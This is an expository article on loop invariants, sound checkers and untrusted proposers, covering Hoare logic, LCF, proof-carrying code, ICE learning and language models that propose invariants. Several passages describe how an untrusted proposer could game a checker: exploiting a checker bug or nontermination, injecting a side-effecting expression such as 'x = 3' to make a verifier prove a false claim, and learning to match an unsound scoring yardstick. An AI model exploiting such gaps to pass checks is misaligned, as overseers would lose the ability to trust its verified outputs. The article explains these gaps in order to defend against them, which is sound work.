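# Untrusted Proposers and Trusted Checkers: From Program Invariants to the Oversight of AI

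## Program invariants and the split between proposer and checker

Program verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. Unlike testing, a proof covers every possible input. Code without loops is fairly easy to verify because a proof can follow it one instruction at a time. But a loop may run three times or three billion times, so a proof cannot follow each pass separately. The standard solution is a loop invariant, a statement about the program's variables that is true before the loop starts and after every pass through it. With a suitable invariant, the proof only has to consider a single pass, however many times the loop runs.

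Suitable invariants are hard to find but much easier to check, so many verification tools have two parts. The proposer produces a candidate by any means, such as a heuristic, a programmer's hunch, or a trained neural network. The checker accepts or rejects the candidate without relying on how the proposer made it. Nobody has to trust the proposer, because the checker rejects wrong guesses. Researchers have also applied this division of labour to AI-written proofs and programs, and several proposals for overseeing capable AI systems depend on it.

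### The three conditions

The logic behind most of this work comes from Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, published in 1969. In today's notation, {P} S {Q} means that if P is true before the program S runs, and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. Now take a loop "while B do S", which repeats the body S for as long as B is true. A statement I proves {P} while B do S {Q} if it meets three conditions:

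1. P ⇒ I. The statement is true when the loop starts.
2. {I ∧ B} S {I}. If the statement is true and the loop goes round once more, the statement is still true after that pass.
3. I ∧ ¬B ⇒ Q. When the loop stops, the statement is strong enough to yield the postcondition.

*Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a study of invariants written by language models, gives the rule in this form. Hoare's own rule for loops has only the second condition as its premise, and his other rules supply the rest. The reasoning is by induction on the number of passes through the loop. A statement that meets the second condition is called inductive. If it holds before a pass, it holds afterward, even when the pass starts from a state the program can never reach. The need to cover unreachable states causes a good deal of trouble in practice, as a small example shows.

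Let x start at 3, and let a loop add 7 to x any number of times. The claim is that x is never 700. Since the loop may stop after any pass, B carries no information about x, and the three conditions become

x = 3 ⇒ I(x),  I(x) ⇒ I(x + 7),  I(x) ⇒ x ≠ 700.

A first guess might be "x is below 700", which is true at the start and implies that x is not 700. But the guess is false of the program, because the 100th pass takes x from 696 to 703.

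"x is above 0" meets the second condition, because adding 7 to a positive number gives a positive number. It also holds at 3, so it is inductive. It fails the third condition because 700 is above 0 too, so although it is an invariant, it does not prove this claim.

One could also propose the claim itself, "x is not 700". The check rejects it, even though it is true of every value the program produces. The second condition has to hold for every x other than 700, and it fails for 693, which one pass takes to 700. The program never reaches 693, but the candidate does not exclude it.

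The invariant "x leaves remainder 3 on division by 7" works. It holds for 3, adding 7 does not change the remainder, and 700 leaves remainder 0 because it is a multiple of 7. Wei and colleagues use this program to make the point that a correct invariant is easy to find, since anything always true will do, but a strong one is hard to find. The invariant that works here mentions neither 700 nor the number of passes, and studying the claim would not suggest it. It came from noticing that the loop does not change the remainder.

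### Finding an invariant and checking one

No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every program that has one and report failure for every program that has none. This follows from Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops (the halting problem). Suppose a claim about a program is true, and consider the set of all states the program can reach. That set contains the starting states, no pass leads out of it, and no state in it violates the claim. Membership in the set is therefore a suitable invariant, provided the logical language can express it. So an invariant exists exactly when the claim is true, and a perfect invariant finder would settle every claim about every program, including the claim that a given program never reaches its last line. Real tools find invariants for some programs and fail on others.

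Checking a given candidate takes far less work, because there are only three implications to check and each covers at most one pass through the loop. Tools usually hand them to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that takes a formula about integers, arrays and similar objects and searches for values that make it true. Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Loop Invariant Generation*, negate each implication and submit the result to the solver Z3. If Z3 answers "unsat", no values break the implication, and a candidate that gets this answer for all three is accepted. If it answers "sat", it also returns values that break the implication. Such a concrete state or step, showing why a candidate fails, is called a counterexample.

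For "x is not 700", the second query asks for an x such that x ≠ 700 and x + 7 = 700, and the solver returns 693. In one of the benchmark programs that Bharti and colleagues ran, the candidate sn = i − 1 failed the third condition. Z3 returned i = 0, size = −2, sn = −1, a state in which the loop is over and the candidate holds, but sn is −1 instead of the required 0. Counterexamples like these are also useful to a proposer that can learn from them.

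The three queries have to stay separate. If a programmer joined all three negations into one query, the solver would search for values that break every condition at once. The statement "x is below 700" breaks only the second condition, so the solver would find no such values and return "unsat", and the tool would accept a false statement.

### Soundness and completeness

A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong candidate, and complete if it never rejects, or gives up on, a right one. Neither property is worth much alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. For safety, though, soundness is the property that matters, because the only bad event is a false acceptance, in which the checker accepts a wrong candidate. Whatever a sound checker accepts is right, regardless of who sent it or why, so an adversary could build a proposer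 that submits a million wrong candidates and gain nothing.

A checker is less useful if it is incomplete, meaning that it fails to accept some candidates that meet the three conditions. Turning down "x is not 700" does not count as incompleteness, because that candidate does not meet them. Incompleteness comes from the solver. For some kinds of arithmetic, no solver can answer every query, and even where one could, it may take too long. Bharti and colleagues gave Z3 five seconds per query. Wei and colleagues let their verifier answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and assume only that the first two answers are reliable. From this they prove that their whole procedure is sound, meaning that if the verifier establishes the candidate, and then establishes the claim assuming the candidate, the claim is true of the original program.

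Most failures in their experiments were timeouts. When they examined 50 of these by hand, only 7 involved a wrong invariant. In another 19 the invariant merely repeated the claim at issue, and in 5 it was strong and non-trivial but the verifier could not use it in time. A user of such a tool loses some proofs that a better solver would have completed, but does not end up believing anything false.

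### Earlier systems on the same plan

The split between proposer and checker is older than machine-learned invariants, and three earlier versions of it show which components must be trusted. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an acceptance to mean what it appears to mean. It normally includes the checker, the compiler that translated it, the hardware it runs on and the specification.

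Robin Milner developed a proof checker called LCF at Stanford in 1972. It stored the proofs it built, and they filled the machine's memory. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* recounts that Milner decided to have the successor, Edinburgh LCF, keep theorems and discard the steps of their proofs, much as a lecturer wipes a small blackboard as a proof goes along. To make this safe, Milner designed a programming language, ML, with a special data type for theorems. A program can obtain a value of that type only by taking an axiom or by applying an inference rule to theorems it already has, and ML's type checker rejects any program that would obtain one another way. The small core that implements the axioms and rules is called the kernel. Users can write any proof-search procedure they like around it. A bad procedure may fail or run forever, but it cannot create a theorem except through the kernel.

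Several proof assistants, the programs in which people write proofs for a machine to check, still use this design, including Isabelle. Its trusted base is the kernel plus ML itself. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, describes the approach as in effect reducing the soundness of the logic to the soundness of the host language's type system. A sceptic who distrusts the kernel has nothing else to inspect. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, contrasts this design with the main alternative, which is to store the complete low-level proof so that the sceptic can run a small checker of their own over it, but this brings back the memory problem that LCF was meant to solve.

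A small kernel can still be wrong. Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently found a flaw in HOL, a descendant of LCF that Gordon built for reasoning about hardware. The flaw was in the rules for defining new constants, which had seemed obviously correct. A user could define a constant as equal to a formula that was true for some types and false for others, then prove the constant equal to both "true" and "false", and from that prove any statement. Adding side conditions on definitions fixed the problem, and Andrew Pitts then proved informally that the amended rules could not introduce an inconsistency.

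Proof-carrying code put the proposer and the checker on different computers. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* considers a host that receives machine code from an untrusted source. The host publishes a safety policy, which might restrict what memory foreign code may read. The producer sends the code with its loop invariants and a proof. The host computes a single formula from the code and the invariants, called the verification condition, whose truth guarantees that the code obeys the policy. It then checks that the proof proves this formula. In Necula's example, a hand-optimised routine that adds up a list of integers, the formula has two parts, one containing the first of the three invariant conditions and the other combining the remaining two.

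The host does not need cryptography or knowledge of who wrote the code. Someone who tampers with the package either invalidates the proof or ends up with different code that is also safe. The producer does the hard work of finding the invariants, so the host does not have to repeat it. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee applied the method to code running inside an operating system. Their packet filters, small programs that pick out network traffic, ran about ten times faster than equivalent filters in the interpreted language then in common use.

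Necula's proof checker was tiny, a couple of pages of code in a naive version, but the verification-condition generator was much larger. Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, put one implementation of the generator at 23,000 lines of C, all of it trusted, and pointed out that a bug there would get the wrong formula proved. The code could then be unsafe even if the proof was valid and the proof checker had no bugs. Appel's remedy was to drop the generator and define the machine's instructions and the safety policy directly in logic. The producer then had to prove, as lemmas, facts that the generator had taken for granted. This made proofs harder to construct but the trusted base about ten times smaller. The extra work belongs with the producer because the producer is the untrusted party.

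Certifying algorithms apply the idea to ordinary computation. In 1993 a researcher sent Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, the developers of the software library LEDA, a graph that their program had declared impossible to draw without crossing edges. A drawing without crossings came with it. According to Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2011), in *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms*, the two needed some days to find the bug, and concluded that a program should justify its answers in a form the user can easily check. A certifying algorithm therefore returns a certificate with each answer, an object that makes the answer easy to check. (Invariants and proofs are certificates too.)

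*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of deciding whether the points of a graph can be coloured red and green so that every edge joins different colours. The certificate for "yes" is such a colouring, and the certificate for "no" is a cycle of odd length, since colours cannot alternate around one. The user has to understand why an odd cycle rules out a colouring (soundness), but need not know that every uncolourable graph contains an odd cycle (completeness), which is the harder theorem.

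### Where an acceptance can mislead

LEDA's checkers were so short that their authors thought them evidently correct. One of them checked maximum matchings. A matching is a set of edges no two of which share an endpoint, and the certificate that a matching is as large as possible is a numbering of the graph's points such that every edge either touches a point numbered 1 or joins two points with the same number, 2 or higher. If n₁ points carry the number 1, n₂ the number 2, and so on, then no matching can have more than

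n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + …

edges, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A matching of exactly that size must be the largest. The published checker tested the numbering and compared the bound with the length of the proposed list of edges. It never looked at the edges in the list. Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow (2019), in *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, report that the omission came to light only when researchers tried to prove the checker correct.

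A graph with three points, a, b and c, and two edges, ab and bc, is enough to exploit the hole. Suppose a and b are numbered 1 and c is numbered 0. The bound is 2, both edges touch a point numbered 1, and the list "ab, bc" has length 2, so the published program accepts it as a maximum matching. But the two edges share b, so the largest matching in this graph has one edge.

This is an implementation gap, a bug that lets a checker accept what its own rules forbid. The rules required a matching, but the code did not test for one. Such a bug is fixed in the checker. Alkassar and colleagues added the missing test, rewrote the program in C and formally verified it. That was feasible because checkers are small. LEDA's matching algorithm ran to 330 lines, and Abdulaziz and colleagues recall that the team briefly considered verifying it too and estimated that this would take several person-years.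 HOL's early definitions are a borderline case because the code followed its rules and the rules were wrong, but the fix again changed the checker and not the users' theorems. Such bugs still occur. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, discusses soundness bugs in Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, three of the leading proof assistants.

A specification gap is a difference between what the proof formally established and what people wanted. The checker makes no mistake. Hoare attached two conditions to the method in 1969: assertions about variables must be able to describe what the user intends, and the machine must behave as the axioms assume. The x-plus-7 loop fails the second condition on ordinary hardware. Every step of its proof is valid, but the proof treats x as a mathematical integer, which can grow without limit. On a machine with 32-bit numbers that wrap around to the bottom of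 their range on overflow, the remainder on division by 7 changes at each wrap, and x equals 700 after about 3.7 billion passes.

A proposer can also exploit nontermination. {P} S {Q} guarantees Q only if S finishes, so a loop that runs forever satisfies every postcondition. The invariant "true" is enough to prove this. It holds at the start, every pass preserves it, and the third condition is never tested because the loop never stops. If the checker uses only this kind of specification, a proposer asked for a program that sorts a list could submit an endless loop and pass. Hoare knew of this limitation but, except for infinite loops, thought it better to prove this conditional kind of correctness and rely on the machine to warn when a run exceeded one of its limits.

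A better checker does not close this second gap, because one side of the comparison exists only in people's heads. Paulson wrote in 2022 that "the proofs mean nothing" if the definitions or the theorem statement are wrong. He singled out computer security, where he thinks researchers have often modelled protocols in dubious ways that favour the result they wanted. His partial remedy is to write formal proofs that people can read. A mathematician who follows one may notice that the steps do not go as expected and trace the problem to a bad definition.

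## ICE: a learner corrected by counterexamples

A solver's counterexample shows that a candidate invariant is wrong, but not always how to repair it. *ICE*, a 2014 paper by Garg, Löding and colleagues, works out what a learning algorithm has to receive from the checker to make steady progress. The paper calls the proposer the learner. The checker is part of a teacher, which also turns each failed check into an example. The learner has no access to the program or the claim. It receives only states, each a list of values for the program's variables, and has to produce a formula that fits them. This restriction is practical because a program may use pointers, objects and a complicated memory model while the invariant it needs concerns two or three integers. ICE stands for implications, counterexamples and examples.

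### Three kinds of counterexample

In each round the learner proposes a candidate H, and the teacher checks the three conditions on a loop invariant. Each kind of failure produces its own kind of answer:

- If the program can enter the loop in a state p outside H, the teacher returns p as a positive example. Every later candidate has to include p.
- If H includes a state p in which the loop can end with the postcondition false, the teacher returns p as a negative example. Every later candidate has to exclude p.
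- If one pass takes a state p inside H to a state p′ outside it, the teacher returns the pair (p, p′), called an implication. Any later candidate that includes p has to include p′ as well.

If nothing fails, H proves the claim and the search ends. Otherwise the learner adds the new example to its sample and proposes another formula that fits the whole sample.

Several earlier learning tools used only positive and negative examples, as standard machine learning does. Garg and colleagues show why this is not enough with a program that scans an array of 100 elements and sets j to 1 when it finds a 1. The array is known to contain a 1 at some position p between 25 and 74, and the claim is that j = 1 at the end. With i as the current position, "if i > p then j = 1" is a suitable invariant. But a learner that has seen positive examples with small i, and negative ones with i near 100, may well propose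 "if i > 50 then j = 1". This fits every example but is not inductive, because one pass through the loop can lead from i = 50, j = 0, p = 25 to i = 51, j = 0, p = 25. The check covers only a single pass, so it cannot determine whether the next candidate should exclude the first state or include the second. With only two labels available, the teacher has to guess.

The program from the previous section, in which x starts at 3 and grows by 7, shows the harm a guessed label can do. Suppose a candidate fails on the pair (5, 12). The program reaches neither value, and neither leads to 700. The invariant "x leaves remainder 3 on division by 7" excludes both values, while "x is not a multiple of 7", which is also a suitable invariant, includes both. Labeling 12 positive rules out the first invariant, and labeling 5 negative rules out the second. If the teacher wrongly labels 693 positive on the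 pair (686, 693), no suitable invariant is left for the learner to find, because 693 leads to 700.

The teacher can avoid this guess by returning the pair itself. Garg and colleagues call a teacher honest if its examples never rule out a suitable invariant, and say that it makes progress if each example rules out the candidate that failed. A teacher restricted to positive and negative examples cannot do both when a candidate's only fault is that it is not inductive.

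### What the learner can express

Suppose the learner's formulas can only exclude single values of x. Its first candidate excludes nothing, and the teacher returns 700 as a negative example. The next candidate, "x is not 700", fails on the pair (693, 700). Since 700 is excluded, 693 must be excluded too. The teacher then returns (686, 693), then (679, 686), and so on into the negative numbers. The search never ends, because any finite list of excluded values that contains 700 has a smallest multiple of 7, and the value 7 below it is still allowed and leads to it.

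Now give the learner formulas of the form "x leaves remainder r on division by m", and let it always propose the one with the smallest m, and then the smallest r, that fits the sample. One possible run takes four rounds:

| Candidate | Teacher's answer |
|---|---|
| every x (m = 1) | 700 is a negative example |
| x is odd (m = 2, r = 1) | implication (3, 10) |
| x leaves remainder 2 on division by 3 | 3 is a positive example |
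| x leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 | accepted |

By the last round, the sample requires the candidate to include 3, and therefore 10, and to exclude 700. The numbers 3 and 10 leave the same remainder only if m divides 7, and m = 1 would include 700, so the only formula left is the one with m = 7 and remainder 3. Other counterexamples would lead the learner to propose a different sequence of formulas, but there are only 25 formulas up to and including the right one, and the learner never proposes the same one twice.

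A learner that can compare x with constants, and join the comparisons with "and" and "or", falls in between. An invariant exists in this language, but it needs 101 separate intervals to include 3, 10, 17 and so on while excluding the multiples of 7 between them up to 700.

All three cases used the same teacher. The learner's hypothesis class, the set of formulas it could propose, determined whether the search succeeded and how long it took. Soundness still depended only on the teacher, so later systems such as LimICE and Loopy could replace the learner with a language model.

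Garg and colleagues built a learner for numerical programs. Its formulas combine comparisons involving at most two variables, such as x + y ≤ 2. It uses the solver Z3 to look for a formula of the simplest shape that fits the sample. It found an invariant for every program in their benchmark set, the slowest in 14.2 seconds. On two of the programs, all four tools they compared it with failed.

### Houdini, decision trees and Horn-ICE

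Houdini, an algorithm that Flanagan and Leino published in 2001, is older than ICE but fits the same scheme. It starts with a list of candidate clauses, proposes all of them joined by "and", and deletes every clause that a counterexample refutes. For the x-plus-7 program, the list might be "x is above 0", "x is below 700", "x is odd", "x is not 700" and "x leaves remainder 3 on division by 7". The pass from 3 to 10 refutes "x is odd", and the pass from 696 to 703 refutes "x is below 700". The remaining three clauses are jointly inductive and imply the claim. The clause "x is not 700" failed on its own but survives here because the remainder clause excludes 693. Without the remainder clause, Houdini would delete everything except "x is above 0" and report that no combination of its clauses proves the claim.

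Houdini can handle implication pairs because it always proposes the strongest conjunction that fits the sample. Any state included in that conjunction is also included in every other conjunction that fits. If a pass leads from that state to p′, every suitable conjunction must include p′ too, so Houdini can treat p′ as a positive example. The result is the largest inductive subset of the clauses. *Invariant Synthesis for Incomplete Verification Engines* (Neider, Garg and colleagues, 2017) points out that n clauses form 2ⁿ conjunctions, yet Houdini needs at most n + 1 rounds, since each failure removes at least one clause. However, Houdini cannot join clauses with "or", so it would find "if i > p then j = 1" only if someone had put that whole statement on the list.

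Decision trees can express any combination of "and", "or" and "not". Each inner node asks a question such as "is x + y ≤ 2?", and each leaf marks the states that reach it as inside or outside the invariant. The classic algorithm builds the tree from the top and picks, at each node, the question that best separates positive from negative examples. It measures how mixed a set of p positive and n negative examples is by the entropy,

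−(p/(p+n)) log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) log₂(n/(p+n)),

which is 0 if all examples have the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly split.

Garg, Neider and colleagues adapted this algorithm to ICE in *Learning Invariants using Decision Trees and Implication Counterexamples*. Ordinary machine learning tolerates a few misclassified examples to get a smaller tree. In ICE, a misclassified example would let the learner repeat a refuted candidate, so they switched that simplification off. States that occur only in implication pairs start without a label. When the algorithm makes a leaf positive, the unlabelled states in it become positive, and so do any states they imply. Negative labels spread the other way, from a state to any states that imply it. The finished tree always fits the sample, whatever rule selects the questions.

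The rule greatly affects speed, though. A rule that ignored implications failed to converge even on some simple programs. Two better rules took implications into account. One estimated the likely labels of unlabelled states, and the other penalised questions that separate the two states in an implication pair. With either rule, the learner solved every program in a set of more than 50, each within the 60-second limit. The 2014 learner timed out on five. On the programs it solved, it took 244 seconds in total, against 57 and 49 for the tree learners. On one program with three irrelevant variables added, the learner took 169 rounds with the estimating rule and 26 with the penalising rule. Garg and colleagues had not expected a heuristic method to converge on every program, and they credited the teacher's corrections.

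An implication pair links only two states. Programs with function calls or several threads need constraints that can link more, because a single condition may involve three or more unknown formulas. D'Souza, Ezudheen and colleagues (2017), in *Horn-ICE Learning for Synthesizing Invariants and Contracts*, describe two threads that share variables x and y, both initially 0. The claim is that x ≤ y once both threads have finished. One style of proof needs 12 formulas, five for points in each thread and two that limit how the threads may interfere. If the learner proposes "true" for all of them, the solver may return x = 2, y = 1, a state that satisfies the final invariant of each thread but violates the claim. At least one of those two invariants must exclude this state, but the check does not show which, so the teacher returns the constraint that they cannot both include it.

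The general form, called a Horn clause, is "if the states d₁, …, dₖ are all included, then d is included". Labels no longer spread so simply, because excluding d requires only that at least one of d₁, …, dₖ also be excluded. The algorithm therefore runs a small solver before it labels each leaf. D'Souza and colleagues proved that it builds a tree fitting all the constraints, if they can be satisfied and the available questions can tell the states apart. The time grows at most in proportion to h·n³, where h is the number of constraints and n is the number of states.

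Their tool verified all 56 single-threaded programs in one set. SeaHorn, an established automatic verifier, verified 43, timed out on 3 and reported errors in 10 correct programs. Correspondence with SeaHorn's developers established that bugs in SeaHorn caused these 10 false alarms. The comparison is not quite even, because D'Souza and colleagues gave their learner a template for its formulas, and SeaHorn's engine needs none. The new tool also solved 24 concurrent and recursive programs, but there was no comparison with SeaHorn on these because it does not handle concurrency. The hardest was Peterson's algorithm, a classic method for keeping two threads from running the same piece of code at once. It needed 8 invariants, 370 rounds and 65 seconds.

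### Convergence and the number of rounds

*Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis* (Löding, Madhusudan and Neider, 2015) gives conditions under which such a search must succeed. The teacher must be honest and make progress, and the learner must be consistent, proposing only candidates that fit the whole sample. The learner then never repeats a candidate or rules out a suitable invariant. If the hypothesis class is finite and contains such an invariant, the search finds one.

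If an infinite class contains a suitable invariant, a learner is sure to find one if it ranks the formulas so that only finitely many are at least as simple as any given formula, and always proposes a simplest formula that fits the sample. Any suitable invariant in the class fits every sample, so the learner never proposes anything more complex and runs out of wrong candidates after finitely many rounds. The remainder learner above works this way, as does the 2014 learner for numerical programs. The learner that excludes single values also obeys the rules, but its class contains no invariant.

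Löding and colleagues add that any such ranking works, even one that has little to do with simplicity. The argument would hold even if the teacher answered only "yes" or "no". It therefore guarantees that the search will end but gives very little information about how long it will take.

*Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (Feldman, Immerman and colleagues, 2020) studies that question. One of its example programs stores a number in n bits, starts it at zero and repeatedly adds even numbers. A further set of bits, which never changes, determines which of the n bits is the lowest. The property to prove is that the n bits are never all 1. An invariant of n short clauses is enough, stating that the lowest bit is 0. A learner that excludes one state at a time, as in the walk down from 700, would eventually finish here, but it would have to exclude every odd number, and there are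 exponentially many.

Better generalisation does not remove the difficulty. Feldman and colleagues proved that, for a class of programs that includes this one, any algorithm that only submits whole candidates and receives counterexamples to inductiveness needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case. The bound holds regardless of computing power and also applies to ICE learners. An algorithm that can also check whether one step from the starting states could violate a single clause finds the invariant in n² queries. Such checks are not enough in general, since the same paper proves an exponential lower bound on the number of these richer queries for a wider class of programs. These bounds do not apply to Houdini because it looks only for conjunctions of clauses from a fixed list.

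The bound for ICE learners assumes that the teacher picks the least helpful counterexamples, but a teacher can choose better ones. In the decision-tree experiments, the teacher looked first for counterexamples with values no larger than 2, then 5, then 10, because loop invariants seldom involve large constants.

### When the checker cannot produce a counterexample

So far every failed check has yielded a real counterexample. But for programs that manipulate linked lists and trees, or specifications about all elements of an array, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the three conditions hold. Verification engines therefore translate each condition into a simpler logic that a solver can decide, for instance by replacing "for all x" with a finite number of instances. If the translated condition is valid, so is the original. If it is not, the solver returns values that violate it, but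 these may not correspond to any real behaviour of the program. If the teacher passed these values to the learner as ordinary examples, they could rule out a correct invariant.

Neider and colleagues instead have the engine report what it failed to prove. The learner builds its candidates from a fixed list of predicates with "and" and "or", and the engine reads off which predicates were true or false in the solver's values. For example, if the engine cannot show that a candidate holds at the start of the loop, and only p₂ and p₅ were false, then it could not have proved "p₂ or p₅" either, so the learner must not propose anything that implies "p₂ or p₅". If the engine cannot derive the postcondition from a candidate, and only p₁ and p₃ were true, then it could not have derived it from "p₁ and p₃" either, so the learner must not propose anything that follows from "p₁ and p₃". A failure of inductiveness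 yields a pair of such constraints, and the learner has to satisfy at least one. These constraints translate exactly into ICE examples, so Houdini and other ICE learners that build formulas of this kind can use them unchanged.

One example is a program that computes the inverse B of a function A stored in an array. Two of the available predicates express the condition that A[B[x]] = x for every x in range. The only difference is that one also mentions inImage, a function that always returns "true". The two are logically equivalent, but the mention of inImage causes the solver to use a fact it would otherwise not use. When a candidate contains both predicates, it fails, and the engine reports that it could not prove the plain version. The learner then drops the plain version, and the proof succeeds with the other.

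The search is still sound with this weaker checker, because the engine accepts a candidate only when it has a valid proof. The search is now guaranteed to converge in finite time if the list of predicates is finite and some combination of them is an invariant that the engine can use to prove the program. It may miss a true invariant if the engine cannot complete the proof with it. The theorem also requires the engine to be "normal", meaning that if it cannot prove a statement, it cannot prove a stronger one, and if it cannot prove a statement from some assumptions, it cannot prove it from weaker ones. A solver that gives up after a time limit does not qualify, because it returns no values to learn from.

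With Houdini as the learner, the method found the needed invariants for all 82 routines in ten benchmark suites of list and tree programs. The median time was under ten seconds for most suites. Many routines had hundreds of candidate predicates, but the search took far fewer rounds than the n + 1 bound. The predicates came from templates designed for lists and trees, and conjunctions of them always sufficed, so the hypothesis class suited the test programs well.

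All these results assume a correct teacher. Löding and colleagues define a teacher as one that accepts exactly the suitable candidates, and Neider and colleagues assume that the translation is sound. The learners don't look for mistakes in the teacher. A decision-tree learner, for example, builds its tree from states and entropies and has no model of the verifier. It could still hit a bug in the teacher by accident. It stops at the first acceptance, so if the teacher wrongly accepted some simple formula, a learner that tries simple formulas first might well reach it before any real invariant. A proposer that knew about the bug could submit that formula in the first round.

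## Language models as proposers of loop invariants

An ICE learner receives only the states that the teacher returns, whereas a language model receives the program's source code and was trained on many similar programs. Given the loop in which x starts at 3 and grows by 7, it may propose "x leaves remainder 3 on division by 7" before receiving any counterexamples. But it may also return a malformed formula, repeat the claim to be proved, or write an expression that changes the program's variables. A decision-tree learner cannot make these mistakes, so the checker must guard against more errors when the proposer is a language model.

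### Code2Inv and an unsound yardstick

Si and colleagues published Code2Inv, an early neural proposer, in 2018. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026), the system turns a program into a graph of its syntax and data flow, from which a neural network builds a candidate invariant. The solver Z3 checks the candidate, and the result serves as the reward for reinforcement learning. Because the reward was only pass or fail and passes were rare, training took thousands of solver queries. Code2Inv solved 106 of 133 small C programs, and the full set became the standard benchmark. It no longer distinguishes between strong models, since Bharti and colleagues found in 2025 that OpenAI's o1 solved every program with its first proposal.

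Pei and colleagues were the first to evaluate large language models on the task, in 2023. They compared the models' answers with the output of Daikon instead of checking them with a verifier. Daikon runs a program on test inputs, records the values of its variables, and reports properties that held in every recorded state. Wei and colleagues point out that this comparison is unsound, because a property that held in the test runs may fail in others. If the tests go through at most ten iterations of the x-plus-7 loop, for example, "x is at most 73" is true of every recorded state. A model that proposed it could receive a perfect score, even though the eleventh iteration takes x to 80.

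The comparison could also mark correct answers wrong. If Daikon reported "a > 0" and the model answered "a ≥ 1", the two did not match, though they are equivalent for integers. And a match earned credit even if the property was too weak to prove anything. A model trained on this score would learn to predict Daikon's output, whether or not it was true.

### Repairing imperfect guesses

Later tools went back to checking by proof. Their designers focused on salvaging nearly correct guesses, because the models of 2023 and 2024 often produced several good clauses along with a bad one.

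*Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues, 2023) presents Loopy, which uses a language model only to propose the clauses of an invariant. Loopy pools the clauses from many of the model's answers and then runs Houdini, an algorithm that removes the clauses the verifier cannot confirm. A correct clause therefore survives even if every answer that contained it also contained a mistake. The number of solver calls grows only in proportion to the number of answers.

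LEMUR treats each proposed invariant as a new goal. Its verifier tries to prove the invariant, and also tries to prove the original claim assuming the invariant holds. If an attempt takes more than 30 seconds, LEMUR prompts the model for further invariants that might help. When a proposed invariant fails, LEMUR backtracks and prompts the model for a repaired version. With GPT-4, LEMUR solved 107 of the 133 Code2Inv programs.

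LaM4Inv prompts a language model for complete invariants and splits them into parts. A bounded model checker, which explores a fixed number of loop iterations, filters out the parts it can refute. LaM4Inv then joins the remaining parts into a new candidate for an SMT solver to check.

Clause2Inv prompts a language model for individual clauses, never for a complete invariant. *BALI* (Wang, Wang and Cheng, 2026) describes how the model supplies simple comparisons such as a > 1, with no "and" or "or", and a separate program combines them into candidate invariants. If a candidate is false at the start of the loop, Clause2Inv prompts the model for new clauses. If a pass through the loop makes the candidate false, Clause2Inv stores the solver's counterexample and sends it to the model. If the candidate is too weak to prove the claim, Clause2Inv prompts the model for something stronger. The system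 is designed this way because the model's answers together often contain all the pieces of a correct invariant, even when no single answer does.

### Quokka's two queries

Wei and colleagues questioned whether this machinery is still necessary now that models have improved. Their system, Quokka, asks the model for a single invariant q at a single place in the program and uses it exactly as given. It then runs two verifier queries in parallel:

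1. Is q true whenever a run of the program reaches that place?
2. If q is assumed there, does the target claim hold?

For the second query, Quokka inserts a statement "assume(q)", which stops any run that reaches it with q false. The verifier answers each query with T (proved), F (refuted) or U (undecided). Three rules turn the two answers into a verdict on the claim:

- If the second answer is F, the claim is false, whatever the first answer is.
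- If the first answer is T and the second is not F, the verdict is the second answer.
- If the first answer is not T and the second is not F, the verdict is U.

The x-plus-7 loop illustrates the rules. Suppose Quokka places the candidate at the head of the loop, which every run reaches before each pass and again before leaving. The claim that x is never 700 is true there, but x can be 703, so the claim that it never is would be false.

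| Claim | Candidate | First answer | Second answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is never 700 | x leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 | T | T | T |
| x is never 700 | x is below 700 | F | T | U |
| x is never 703 | x is below 700 | F | T | U |
| x is never 703 | x is above 0 | T | F | F |

In the third row, the assumption stops the run that would have violated the claim, so the second query succeeds even though the claim is false. Quokka avoids accepting the claim only because the first query fails.

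The soundness proof by Wei and colleagues assumes that the verifier's own T and F answers are correct. Only the second rule can produce T, and it requires both answers to be T. In that case q is true on every run of the original program, so the inserted assumption never stops a run. The program therefore has the same runs with or without the assumption, and a claim proved for one version holds for the other. For F, the verifier has found that some run violates the claim even with the assumption in place. An assumption can remove runs but cannot add any, so this run also exists in the original program, and the first rule does not need q to be true.

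The first query is less strict than the three conditions on a loop invariant. It requires q to be true on every run, but not inductive, because UAutomizer, the verifier Quokka uses, can search for additional invariants on its own. "x is not 700" fails the inductive check but could pass the first query. It still would not help, because the second query becomes trivial and the first becomes the original problem. This happened in the sampled timeouts in which the model had merely repeated the claim.

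The soundness proof assumes that inserting q does nothing except stop some runs, but a C expression can also change a variable. For example, "x = 3" sets x to 3 and then counts as true because its value is not zero. If a model proposed it as an invariant of the x-plus-7 loop, the first query would always succeed. In the second query, x would go back to 3 at the head of the loop and never exceed 10, so the verifier would "prove" the false claim that x is never 703. Quokka prevents this with a syntactic filter that runs before the verifier and rejects any candidate that would update a variable. The prompt also tells the model not to write such expressions, but soundness cannot depend on the model following that instruction. The filter is a few lines of code and belongs to the trusted base, along with the verifier.

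King and Koutavas (2026), in *Learning from Mutants*, guard against the same kind of interference in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Their model can return only a list of invariant expressions, which the system inserts into a fresh copy of the original program for each attempt. The system ignores proposals for loops outside the current method and restores those loops' own invariants. The model therefore cannot edit the specification or weaken another part of the proof.

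### How much the models help

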